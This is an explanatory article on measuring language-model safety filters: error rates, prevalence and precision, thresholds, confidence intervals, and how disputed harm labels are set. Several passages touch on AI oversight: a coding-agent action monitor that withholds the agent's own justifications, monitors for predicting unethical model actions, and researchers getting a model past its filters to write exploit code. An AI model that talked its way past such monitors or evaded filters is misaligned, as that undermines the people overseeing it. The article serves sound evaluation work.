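# Measuring the errors of safety filters for language models

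## What a filter's error rates mean

A safety filter is a classifier that takes a language model's output, often together with the user's request, and returns yes or no depending on whether the text breaks a policy. The policy is a set of written rules defining which outputs count as harmful. A developer may run several filters side by side, each with its own policy, such as one for biology and one for fraud.

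Filters make two kinds of mistake. They flag some harmless outputs, such as an explanation of a patient's lab results, and they let some harmful ones through. Measuring a filter mostly means counting these mistakes and dividing each count by the right total. The arithmetic is simple and is the same as for a medical screening test, but it gives surprising results when the target is very rare, as harmful outputs usually are.

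### What a filter classifies, and when

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes between requests that its filters stop before the model has produced anything and requests that they stop after part of the answer has gone out. The user can then edit the message and retry, or send it to a less capable model. Some systems switch models automatically, which is known as a fallback. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a fallback that sends requests flagged by the Claude Fable 5 model's biology filter to Opus 5, which has weaker biological capabilities. With a fallback, a user whose request is wrongly flagged gets a worse answer instead of no answer.

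Some filters don't block anything. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) presents a classifier for teams that review logged conversations. It flags conversations for a reviewer to read, so a wrong flag wastes the reviewer's time.

The unit that a filter judges also varies. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for models that write out their reasoning before they answer, requires separate verdicts on the prompt, the reasoning and the final response. Ovalle and colleagues score requests and responses separately, with the earlier turns of the conversation as context. *SITO* (Tuzhykov, 2026) audits a commercial service that screens messages between people, and submits each multi-turn conversation as a single text. For AI agents, which run commands as well as write text, the unit can be a single action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a filter that checks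 a coding agent's riskier actions, such as shell commands, before they run. The filter receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's own prose, so that a persuasive justification from the agent cannot change the verdict.

A filter's error rate depends on whether it is measured per exchange (one request and its answer) or per conversation. If a filter wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless exchanges, and its errors are independent, a harmless conversation of 20 exchanges has almost a 10% chance of at least one wrong flag. The errors probably aren't independent, since a conversation tends to stay on one topic, such as virology, and the real figure would then be lower.

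### The two-by-two table

Scoring a filter requires a reference label for each item, a label that the scorer treats as the truth. People disagree about what is harmful, and every source of labels has its own errors, but we assume for now that the labels are correct.

Take a filter that processes 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. It catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. These numbers are invented, and they describe what sounds like a good filter. Rounded slightly, the outcomes are:

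| | Filter flags it | Filter lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives, or misses) | 100 |
| Harmless | 5,000 (false positives) | 994,900 (true negatives) | 999,900 |
| Total | 5,090 | 994,910 | 1,000,000 |

All the usual rates come from dividing one number in this table by another.

| Rate | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | all harmful ÷ everything | 100 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.01% |
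| Flag rate | all flags ÷ everything | 5,090 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.51% |
| Recall | caught harmful ÷ all harmful | 90 ÷ 100 = 90% |
| False-negative rate | misses ÷ all harmful | 10 ÷ 100 = 10% |
| False-positive rate | flagged harmless ÷ all harmless | 5,000 ÷ 999,900 = 0.5% |
| Precision | caught harmful ÷ all flags | 90 ÷ 5,090 = 1.8% |
| False discovery rate | flagged harmless ÷ all flags | 5,000 ÷ 5,090 = 98.2% |
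| False omission rate | misses ÷ everything unflagged | 10 ÷ 994,910 = 0.001% |

Recall and the false-negative rate add up to 100%, and so do precision and the false discovery rate. The list omits accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, because it is nearly useless here. A filter that never flags anything would have an accuracy of 99.99%, which is higher than this filter's 99.5%.

The false omission rate has a similar problem. One miss in roughly 99,500 unflagged exchanges sounds excellent, but the filter still misses a tenth of the harmful exchanges. A filter that never flags anything would also have a low false omission rate, 0.01%.

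The flag rate is the easiest of these to measure and the least informative about errors, because it uses no reference labels. When Anthropic retrained its biology filter in August 2026, it reported that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in testing. This figure measures the change in how often the filter fires, whether correctly or not. Most of the drop is presumably in false positives, since the first version deliberately blocked almost all biology queries, but the figure alone can't confirm that or show whether misses increased.

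### Prevalence and precision

The precision of 1.8% tends to surprise people. The filter flags about 55 harmless exchanges for every harmful one, even though it is wrong about only one harmless exchange in 200. Harmless exchanges are so much more common that the small share flagged by mistake far outnumbers the harmful exchanges flagged, even though the filter catches nearly all of the harmful ones. Psychologists call the failure to allow for this the base-rate fallacy.

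Precision follows from three quantities. Write π for prevalence, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate:

precision = πr ÷ (πr + (1 − π)f)

Holding recall at 90% and the false-positive rate at 0.5%, and changing only the prevalence, gives:

| Prevalence | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99.4% |
| 8% | 94.0% |
| 1% | 64.5% |
| 0.1% | 15.3% |
| 0.01% | 1.8% |

Test sets often fall near the top of this table and live traffic near the bottom. In Tuzhykov's audit, for example, the service's detector for social engineering (manipulating people into giving up money or access) had a precision of 95.7%, a recall of 92.5% and a false-positive rate of 4.3% on a test set that was about half harmful. If only 1% of messages were harmful, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 18%. Tuzhykov reports a more cautious 8.3%, using the low end of the plausible range for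 recall and the high end for the false-positive rate.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict another model's unethical actions before they happen, reports precision at an assumed prevalence of 8%. No monitor in the study had both a false-negative rate of 25% or less and a precision of 70% or more. The 8% is borrowed from the rate of malicious user requests, because nobody had a figure for the misbehaviour itself. At a lower prevalence the same monitors would have lower precision, so a precision figure means little unless the prevalence is also stated.

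Whether 1.8% is bad depends on what happens to flagged exchanges. If a team reviews them, reading 5,090 exchanges to find 90 harmful ones is far better than reading a million. But if the system refuses a paying customer each time it flags an exchange, 5,000 mistaken refusals is a lot for stopping 90 harmful exchanges.

Recall and the false-positive rate don't depend on prevalence, so they are easier to compare between datasets, but they do depend on what kinds of harmful and harmless material each dataset contains. In Tuzhykov's test, the service flagged 10 of 171 harmless texts (5.8%) that were made by editing only the harmful part out of a harmful message. It flagged 8 of 624 ordinary messages on the same topics (1.3%) and none of the 358 other harmless texts, which were warnings, accounts of past incidents and everyday chat. A tester could get almost any false-positive rate between 0%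 and 6% by changing the mix of harmless texts.

### Thresholds

Most filters compute a score and flag everything that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful outputs but also flags more harmless ones, and raising it does the reverse. Some filters are language models that answer only "safe" or "unsafe", with no visible score. For these, *TWGuard* (2026), a study of filters for Taiwanese usage, uses the probability that the model assigns to its first word as the score.

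Choosing the threshold is as much a policy decision as a statistical one. Anthropic set the boundary of its biology filter some way into the benign side of a spectrum that runs from clearly benign to clearly harmful. The content between that boundary and the dual-use material is probably harmless, but the company blocks it as a safety margin so that the filter misses less harmful content. Under the policy's own definition of harm, everything the filter flags in this margin is a deliberate false positive.

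One filter can have many pairs of error rates, depending on its threshold, so a fair comparison sets every filter's threshold by the same rule. Ovalle and colleagues chose, for each model, the lowest threshold that flagged no more than 5% of safe items on their own benchmark. At that threshold, their classifier caught 78.6% of harmful requests and 93.2% of harmful responses. A general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, caught only 46.6% of harmful requests at the 5% limit, although it had scored almost the same as their classifier on requests by F1, a common measure that averages precision and recall (88.5% against 88.8%). Ovalle and colleagues attribute this to reasoning models' scores bunching up near 0 and 1, which leaves little room for a threshold that separates real violations from safe items that resemble them.

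They also advise teams to set thresholds using a labelled sample of their own conversations, which seems right. A 5% limit may suit a benchmark, but in the million-exchange example it would allow about 50,000 wrong flags.

Developers can reduce the trade-off by chaining filters. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a first filter that uses little compute and has two thresholds. It decides the cases that score above the upper threshold or below the lower one, and passes the rest to a language model that uses more compute. Anthropic's filter for coding agents has a quick first stage, tuned to err towards blocking, and a slower second stage that re-examines only what the first stage flagged. Adding the second stage cut the share of harmless actions wrongly blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. The second stage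 can only remove flags, so it can't catch dangerous actions that the first stage missed.

In the million-exchange example, the first stage alone would catch about 93 of the 100 harmful exchanges and wrongly flag 85,000 harmless ones. The full chain would catch 83 and wrongly flag 4,000. Using the first stage alone therefore adds around 8,000 wrong flags for each extra harmful exchange caught.

### Confused denominators

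The names of these rates sound alike and researchers do mix them up, sometimes in ways that change the conclusion.

Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, sent adversarial prompts in English and Hausa to three language models and had another model judge each response as safe or unsafe. Human experts checked 270 of the verdicts and agreed with 234. Said and Sani report a false-positive rate of 3.7% and a false-negative rate of 9.6%, and conclude that the automated judge "is rarely too strict". But these rates correspond to 10 and 26 errors out of 270, so both appear to use the whole sample as the denominator. The reported precision of 94.4% implies about 169 correct "unsafe" verdicts, which leaves about 65 correct "safe" ones. On those counts, the judge marked 10 of 75 safe responses as unsafe and 26 of 195 unsafe responses as safe. Both rates are about 13%,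 so the judge was about as likely to misclassify a safe response as an unsafe one.

A different mix-up occurs in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents that post on a social network. The researchers used a language model to flag posts that revealed private facts about the agents' owners, then checked samples by hand. Of 376 posts flagged with high confidence, 45 were harmless, which they call a false-positive rate of 12.0%. Of 361 unflagged posts, 6 contained a disclosure, which they call a false-negative rate of 1.7%. The first figure is a share of flagged posts and the second is a share of unflagged posts, so they are a false discovery rate and a false omission rate.

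The paper's totals are enough to estimate the real rates. There were 6,220 high-confidence flags, 3,381 medium-confidence flags (41.1% of them wrong in the hand-checked sample) and 33,480 unflagged posts. Scaling up the samples gives roughly 8,000 posts with a genuine disclosure. The main analysis uses only the high-confidence flags, so it misses about 2,500 of those posts, or nearly a third. Its false-positive rate is about 2%, compared with the published 12.0%. Even if the medium-confidence flags count as catches, the false-negative rate is about 7%, four times the published 1.7%. Luo and colleagues wanted a conservative count of disclosures, so the misses may not hurt their argument much, but a reader who took 1.7% as the share of disclosures missed would think the detector caught almost all of them.

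Authors could prevent all of this by printing the four counts from the two-by-two table alongside the percentages.

### Confidence intervals

A rate measured on a sample is an estimate of the true rate. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, if the sampling were repeated many times, about 95% of such ranges would contain the true rate. The textbook formula is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the measured rate and n is the number of items in its denominator. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, showed that this formula gives ranges that are too narrow on small test sets, and a range of zero width when the sample contains no errors. They recommend either a Bayesian method or the Wilson interval, which with z = 1.96 is (p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n). The Wilson interval pulls the estimate a little towards 50%, as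 if the sample held about four extra items, half of them errors. For recall, n counts only the harmful items in the test set. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, works through an example with a recall of 88%. With 300 harmful items the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 91%, and with 30 it runs from 72% to 96%.

Several of the figures above are uncertain because they come from small samples. Anthropic's 17% miss rate for its coding-agent filter is based on 52 real dangerous actions, so the Wilson interval is about 9% to 30%. Tuzhykov's service flagged none of the about 115 harmless English messages in the payment-fraud test, but with so few messages, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 3.2%. That rate would produce 32,000 wrong flags in the million-exchange example.

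Larger samples narrow the interval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later test in which the coding-agent filter blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands. That is 89%, with an interval of 87% to 91% if the trials are independent. Trials that reuse the same few commands, or several texts from one person, provide less information than the same number of independent trials, and Anglin found that the formula needs adjusting when texts cluster in this way.

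An interval accounts only for random variation in sampling, not for differences between the sample and real traffic. For example, Anthropic also measured a 7% miss rate on synthetic attacks written to defeat the filter, and warns readers not to take it as the miss rate on real traffic. An interval also doesn't correct for wrong reference labels. Wrong labels can come from raters (people paid by developers or their vendors to label outputs), partner organisations with knowledge or authority that the developer lacks, users (through their reports, appeals and approvals), and judge models (language models that assign labels).

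## Deciding what the correct label is when people disagree about harm

To count a filter's mistakes, someone must first decide the correct label for every output in the test set. Raters start from the policy, but a policy written in general terms leaves them a lot of freedom. Developers therefore expand it into labelling rules that specify what the filter covers, how much of the conversation a rater should consider, and how to handle text that could help either an attacker or a defender.

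### From policy to labelling rules

The testing firm Artificial Analysis worked with the chip maker NVIDIA to compare safety filters in *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, which includes a short but complete policy on harmful content. The policy distinguishes requests for harmful content, depictions (messages that contain harmful content) and benign mentions, which raise a sensitive topic for purposes such as education, news or fiction. A request or harmful depiction breaks the policy if it concerns one of nine listed subjects, such as weapons or fraud, but a benign mention never does. Six worked examples follow, three that break the policy and three that do not.

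Small differences in policy wording change the labels. One of the six examples is a request for a romantic sex scene between consenting adults, which the firm's policy treats as safe. NVIDIA's template for one of its filters lists "Sexual" as an unsafe category, and the policy of Qwen (2025), the team that makes the Qwen3Guard filters, covers "any sexual imagery, references, or descriptions featuring individuals". A rater who followed either of those would probably mark the same request as unsafe.

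Anthropic has published much more detailed rules for the cybersecurity filter on its Claude Fable 5 model, sorting requests into four groups:

| Group | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | ransomware, malware development, log tampering | block |
| High-risk dual use | penetration testing, exploit development | block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | allow many, block a large fraction |
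| Benign use | debugging, patching, reverse engineering of malware | allow |

The company settles dual-use cases by comparing what attackers and defenders would gain. For example, the policy prohibits some techniques for evading detection, even though defenders regularly use them, because they can do so much damage and appear so often in real attacks. A separate list names topics that the filter does not cover, including scams that involve no malware, cheating in games and the theft of cryptocurrency wallets.

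Applying some of these rules requires knowledge that an ordinary rater doesn't have. For example, finding software vulnerabilities counts as high-risk if other widely available models could not easily find the same ones. A rater can't tell that from the text, and the right answer changes as other models improve, so a label that was correct in July may be wrong by December. Labels under a rule like this need a date, and someone has to revisit them.

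The correct label can depend on context as well as wording. *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) cites earlier work in which raters sometimes reversed their judgement of whether a comment was toxic after seeing the post it replied to. In Anthropic's high-risk group, whether a request is legitimate or harmful depends on who is asking and with whose permission, and the conversation may contain no evidence of either. When it contains none, the labelling rules have to state what raters should assume. For Fable 5, Anthropic blocks such requests until it has better ways to restrict access to people it can trust.

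Raters may also see only the request, not the model's answer. The Qwen team found that public datasets and filters disagree more about requests than about responses, and suggests that their makers treat risk differently. Some let a borderline request through because they assume the model will answer it safely, while others prefer to block it before the model answers. Both approaches are reasonable, but they produce opposite labels for the same request.

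### Error against the policy and error against harm

Evaluators can judge a filter's verdict by whether it followed the developer's rules or by whether the text was harmful. Publications often don't specify which standard their error rates use, and the two standards can give very different rates when the developer has built in a safety margin.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the safety margin in the company's cybersecurity filters, which is like the biology filter's, is much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. If a filter blocks a harmless request inside the margin, it works as its developer intended, but the user still doesn't get an answer.

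The million-exchange example from the previous section shows how much this matters. Suppose that 5,000 of the harmless exchanges fall inside a safety margin and that the filter flags 4,000 of them:

| | Exchanges | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless, inside the margin | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| Harmless, outside the margin | 994,900 | 1,000 |

The same 5,090 flags then produce two sets of rates:

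| | Scored against harm | Scored against the blocking rules |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 80% |
| Precision | 1.8% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 0.5% | 0.1% |

An engineer checking whether training worked needs the right-hand column, but the left-hand column matters to users and to anyone asking whether the filter is worth using. A developer who published a precision of 80% without explaining the margin would give the impression that four out of five blocked users intended harm.

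Misses are ambiguous in the same way. In June 2026 Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's filters and had it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The US government responded with export controls, which it lifted on June 30. Anthropic reported that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. It described the behaviour as a borderline case that its filters block out of caution. On that account, the filter missed something it was supposed to block, but nobody gained a dangerous capability. However, Anthropic was judging its own product. Its published list also classes exploit development as high-risk dual use, so a rater working from that list could reasonably record the exploit code as a serious miss.

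A text can also be harmful but outside a filter's scope. A letter designed to trick a pensioner out of their savings is plainly harmful, but the cybersecurity filter doesn't cover it unless it involves malware. The right label for that filter is "no", and a separate fraud filter has to catch the letter. If raters label by their own sense of harm, they will mark the letter "yes", and the cybersecurity filter's correct "no" will be counted as a miss.

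Some newer filters take the policy as an input, so a tester can check directly whether they follow it. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) evaluates two such models, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. OpenAI supplied several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference labels under every policy. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5-thinking, a general-purpose model, and 52.2% for OpenAI's internal classifier.

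These numbers are low partly because a model gets credit only when it is right on every policy. If a test used five policies and errors were independent, a model that was right 86% of the time on each policy would get all five right only about 47% of the time. With ten policies, it would need to be right about 93% of the time on each to reach 46%. OpenAI does not give the number of policies or the score for each one, so the 46.3% can't be converted into an error rate for any single policy. It also can't be used to tell how many errors came from the model misreading a policy and how many from wrong reference labels.

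### One filter, several sets of labels

Most published comparisons test filters on public datasets whose makers labelled them under different rules. Artificial Analysis notes that the field has no common standard for evaluating these filters. For filters that accept a policy, the firm wrote one broad policy for each type and used it unchanged on three datasets, all labelled under other rules. A filter that followed the supplied policy perfectly would still have lost points wherever that policy and the dataset's rules differed.

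Qwen's results show how large the effect can be. Its Qwen3Guard filters label content as safe, unsafe or controversial. The controversial label is for content whose harmfulness depends on context or the application. The filter treats controversial items as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode. The table gives F1 scores on requests from three datasets for Qwen's largest filter and two filters from other developers.

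| Filter | ToxicChat | OpenAI Moderation | Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | 68.9 | 68.8 | 91.4 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, loose | 82.8 | 81.3 | 76.0 |
| WildGuard-7B | 70.8 | 72.1 | 89.4 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 69.4 | 82.1 | 70.3 |

WildGuard scores 19 points higher than ShieldGemma on Aegis but 10 points lower on OpenAI Moderation. Switching Qwen's filter from strict to loose mode lowers its score by 15 points on Aegis and raises it by more than 12 on each of two other benchmarks, even though the model classifies each item the same way in both modes and only the treatment of contested items changes.

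Qwen's headline average for this filter, 90.0 over seven English datasets, uses the score of whichever mode did better on each dataset. Based on the published scores, either mode alone averages about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of a competing filter, PolyGuard. A company using the filter on its own traffic would have to choose a mode without a benchmark's labels for checking which one fits.

Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, trained the same model by the same method on three datasets. The version trained on ToxicChat had an F1 score of 82.3 on ToxicChat's own test set and 73.4 on WildGuardMix's. The version trained on WildGuardMix scored 89.1 on WildGuardMix and 68.0 on ToxicChat. Subject matter and prevalence probably explain some of the difference, since only about 7% of ToxicChat's test prompts are toxic and F1 falls when harmful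 items are rare. But a filter also learns its dataset makers' idea of harm, and labels that follow that idea count as errors wherever a benchmark defines harm differently.

### Cohen's kappa

Even when raters work from the same rules, they don't always agree. The obvious measure is the share of items to which two raters give the same label, but for rare harms this is almost useless, just as accuracy is for a filter. Suppose two raters each read 1,000 outputs. Each flags 20 of them as harmful, and they have 10 of those in common:

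| | Rater B flags | Rater B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A flags | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Rater A passes | 10 | 970 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

They agree on 980 outputs out of 1,000, or 98%. Yet each rater rejects half of the other's flags.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each kept flagging at the same rate but picked outputs at random. Its formula is

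κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two raters who each flag 2% of outputs at random would both flag 0.04% of them (0.02 × 0.02) and both pass 96.04% (0.98 × 0.98), so they would agree on 96.08% by chance. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. If the raters actually agree on 98% of outputs, kappa is (0.98 − 0.9608) ÷ (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.49. With the same 98% agreement, kappa would be 0.96 if each rater had flagged half of the outputs.

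The raters' disagreement in the example also limits what we can learn about a filter from these labels. If rater A's labels are the reference and rater B's labels are treated as the filter's output, B has a recall of 50% and a precision of 50%. A filter that worked as well as a second human would therefore appear to perform very badly.

Kappa depends on how common harmful items are in the test set. If two raters each catch 90% of harmful items and wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless ones, with independent errors, kappa is about 0.81 on a test set that is half harmful and about 0.58 on one that is 1% harmful. A low kappa on rare harms therefore doesn't prove that the raters are bad. It is more informative to report the four counts behind kappa, which are the items both raters called harmful, the items both called harmless, and the items only the first or only the second called harmful.

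Real datasets show this pattern. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes a hate-speech dataset of about 24,000 tweets with a reported agreement of 92%. A majority of coders marked 5% of the tweets as hate speech, but all coders agreed on that label for only 1.3% of the tweets. On a popular Reddit forum, pairs of expert moderators reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.46 (this variant of kappa also handles more than two raters).

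### What a large panel shows

Most labelling projects use three to five raters per item, too few to show how opinion is distributed. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, used far more. They took conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. For one part of the dataset, 123 raters in the United States, recruited to balance age and ethnic groups, each read the same 350 conversations and judged the chatbot's final reply. The team removed 19 raters for low-quality work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 ratings per conversation. A second part has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from raters in India and the United States.

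Each rater answered 16 questions about matters such as harmful content, bias and misinformation. A single "yes" made that rater's overall verdict "unsafe". Just over 60% of the overall verdicts were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure". Under this rule, even a rater who wrongly answered "yes" only 1% of the time on each question, independently, would judge 15% of harmless conversations "unsafe".

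Trust-and-safety experts also labelled the 350 conversations. One expert gave each label and a reason, and a pool of five checked them. The experts' label differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of conversations: in 30% the experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe", and in 4% the experts said "safe" and the crowd said "unsafe". A filter that reproduced the crowd's majority perfectly would therefore be 100% accurate by the crowd's labels but 66% accurate by the experts', and most of its errors would be unsafe conversations that it labelled safe.

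Neither group is obviously wrong. The experts belong to the staff who define the guidelines for raters, so their labels may be closer to the policy's intended meaning, while the crowd's may be closer to what ordinary users find objectionable. If this guess about the cause is right, the disagreement is another case where labels based on policy differ from labels based on harm.

The data also show that, on contested items, the usual reference label depends heavily on which raters happen to be on a small panel. If 40% of the population would call a conversation unsafe, a majority vote of three randomly chosen raters would label it unsafe 35% of the time, and a vote of five would do so 32% of the time. With 104 raters, this would happen only about 2% of the time.

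### Slips, unclear rules and different values

Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate sincere disagreement from noise caused by rater error or poor task design. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. More raters or better checking will reduce careless errors. A clearer rule will help if raters interpret the policy differently. But if they interpret it the same way and still disagree about harm, somebody has to decide whose view counts.

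Asking the same person to label the same item again, after enough time to forget it, exposes the slips. Gordon and colleagues turn this into an estimate. They assume that each rater has a primary label for an item, the one the rater would give most often over many attempts, and departs from it with probability p. The two attempts differ if exactly one of them departs, so the rate of self-disagreement is

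r = 2p(1 − p), which gives p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) ÷ 2

The researchers applied this method to a dataset from Google's Jigsaw unit, which had 1.8 million online comments and about 100,000 repeat labels. For one group of contested comments, raters contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which gives p of about 0.18. If 60% of raters called such a comment toxic, the formula for yes-or-no labels estimates that (0.60 − 0.18) ÷ (1 − 0.36), or roughly 65%, really hold that view. By this estimate, slips made opinion look slightly more divided than it was, but about a third of raters still sincerely disagreed.

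The researchers tested the correction on 2,662 cases in which the same person had labelled a comment at least three times, so that the person's usual answer was known. The correction closed only 27% of the gap between measured accuracy and the accuracy based on those usual answers.

Repeat labelling also can't distinguish an unclear rule from a difference in values, because a person can misread a rule the same way every time. Written reasons help to separate the two. For example, two raters might disagree about a request to break into a company's network, where the user claims to have the company's permission. If one writes "authorised test" and the other writes "no proof of authorisation", they have found a gap in the rules, which the developer can close by stating whether a user's word is enough. If instead one writes "the policy covers this, but I don't think it hurts anyone", more instructions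 won't produce agreement. That rater is judging harm instead of applying the policy, and a separate question about harm would record the opinion without distorting the policy label.

Chen and Zhang tested a version of this sorting. For each item, they measured how unsure individual raters were and how much the raters disagreed. Unsure raters got more context. Where raters were confident but divided, a group discussed the item and wrote new guidelines. In a task on toxic comments, context reduced uncertainty by 25.7% among the most ambiguous tenth of items, and the new guidelines reduced disagreement by 11.2% among the most disputed tenth. In a more neutral task, judging how similar two words are, guidelines reduced disagreement by 22.2%. The smaller effect for toxicity is consistent with more of that disagreement being about values, but two tasks are weak evidence. Giving context for every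 item slightly increased disagreement in both tasks.

Guidelines help raters agree, but perhaps less than developers hope. Gordon and colleagues cite a study in which giving raters a definition of hate speech did little to improve their agreement.

### The ceiling on measurable accuracy

A filter has to give one verdict on each output. If 40% of raters sincerely think an output is harmful and 60% think it is harmless, at least 40% will disagree with any verdict. If filters are judged by how many people agree with them, the best possible filter always sides with the majority, but it still makes errors by that measure because the minority disagrees with it.

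For rare harms, this limit barely lowers accuracy but can greatly lower recall. Suppose raters label 1,000 outputs. They all agree that 970 are harmless and 10 are harmful, and 40% of them call each of the other 20 harmful. The majority-following filter flags only the 10 clear cases. Its accuracy, averaged over raters, is 99.2%. But the average rater considers 18 outputs harmful (the 10 clear ones and 8 of the contested ones), so the filter's recall is 10 ÷ 18, or 56%. The filter could catch more by also flagging the contested outputs, but most raters would consider those 20 flags wrong.

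Gordon and colleagues calculated this ceiling for five datasets, after removing what they estimated to be slips. For Jigsaw's comments, a classifier that predicted the majority label perfectly would reach a precision of 77% and a recall of 49% against individual raters' own views. The accuracy of such a classifier would be 62.6% for rating the credibility of articles and 79.5% for rating adult content on web pages. The ceiling was higher on two standard tasks where people mostly agree, at 91.1% for recognising objects in small images and 99.7% for identifying which sense of a word a sentence uses.

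They also tested a trained toxicity model. Measured against majority labels, its recall was 83% and its area under the ROC curve was 0.97. (The area is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one.) Measured against individual people's views, its recall was 50% and its area was 0.73. The model and its outputs were the same in both tests, so the higher figures mostly show how well it had learned to predict the majority vote.

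There are two reasons not to take the ceiling too literally. Someone who would call a comment toxic may still be content for a site to leave it up, and Gordon and colleagues accept that their method gives no credit for a verdict that a person disagrees with but would tolerate. The ceiling also depends on what the test measures. If it measures whether a filter follows a policy, only disagreement about what the policy means lowers the ceiling. When a policy clearly bans instructions for making nerve gas, for example, it doesn't matter that some raters find them harmless.

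Dropping contested items from the test set raises the score a filter can achieve, but the deployed filter will still have to classify such items, and it is most likely to be wrong on them.

### Ways to combine labels

Once a developer has fixed the slips and clarified the rules, they must still decide how to label the items that raters disagree on. Suppose ten raters judge a joke about a religious minority. Four call it harmful, including all three who belong to that minority, and six call it harmless.

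**Majority vote** labels the joke harmless. This is the usual method, and it is cheap and good at removing independent mistakes. If each rater errs 10% of the time, a vote of three errs 2.8% of the time and a vote of five about 0.9%. It doesn't correct mistakes that raters share, and it treats a consistent minority view like a random mistake. It also reflects only the majority view among the raters the developer hired.

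**Expert ruling** lets someone with authority over the policy or knowledge of the subject decide the label. These labels are usually more consistent with the rules, and a crowd's opinion may be worth very little on weapons or malware. Developers can also consult experts on the rules themselves, as Anthropic did when it rewrote the rules for its biology filter. But a handful of people then settle questions that divide the public, and experts also disagree with each other. In the DICES data, choosing experts over the crowd changed a third of the labels.

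A developer can also choose **a jury**. In the example, a jury with half of its seats reserved for the religious minority would probably find the joke harmful, since all of the minority raters and one in seven of the others did. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) built a system that learns to predict how each rater in a dataset would label a new comment. A moderator chooses the jury's mix of people, and the system repeatedly draws jurors to match, predicts their votes and combines them. Eighteen moderators of online communities set up juries to judge toxic comments. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the dataset's implicit jury, and using them changed 14% of the verdicts.

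The advantage of a jury is that someone has to state openly whose opinions count, a choice that goes unnoticed in a majority vote. The 14% shows only that this choice matters, since there was no agreed answer to judge the new verdicts against. Whoever picks the jury can also determine the result. The jurors' votes in this system are predictions, which are a weak basis for reference labels, so a tester who wants a jury's verdict on a few hundred items would do better to recruit real jurors.

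**Keeping the whole distribution** would record the joke as 40% harmful. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) cites earlier findings that training on such disagreement can make models more accurate and better calibrated, and can reveal minority views and ambiguities in the task. For measurement, the distribution lets a tester report errors on clear and contested items separately, which seems to me its most useful application. However, a reliable distribution needs many more raters per item, and the filter must still either block the joke or allow it. The distribution also shows how many people object but not who they are.

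Qwen's "controversial" label is a cheaper version of this approach that uses disagreement between models. Qwen trained one model to lean towards "unsafe" and another to lean towards "safe", and marked the items on which they disagreed. The label therefore identifies items near the boundary for those models, which may or may not be the items people disagree about.

**Reporting error by rater group** scores the filter separately against the labels of each group. A filter that lets the joke through agrees with six of the seven raters outside the minority and with none of the three inside it. A single overall rate would hide this difference. Small samples make the method less reliable. After low-quality raters were removed, the DICES panel had 25 white and 13 multiracial members, and dividing them further by age or sex leaves very few people in each subgroup, so some apparent differences will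 be due to chance. Differences between groups can also depend on the statistic used. Aroyo and colleagues found that Latino raters agreed with each other most on a standard reliability measure, but white raters agreed most when measured by the share who chose the most popular answer.

For a narrow policy on weapons or malware, an expert ruling with written reasons is probably the best reference label. Harassment and hate speech are harder to label, and a majority label for them should at least come with the distribution of votes and the results for the groups most often targeted. Developers can postpone some of this choice by storing every rater's vote and reason. The storage costs almost nothing, and nobody can reconstruct the votes later from a majority label.

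## Measuring how often harmless outputs are blocked

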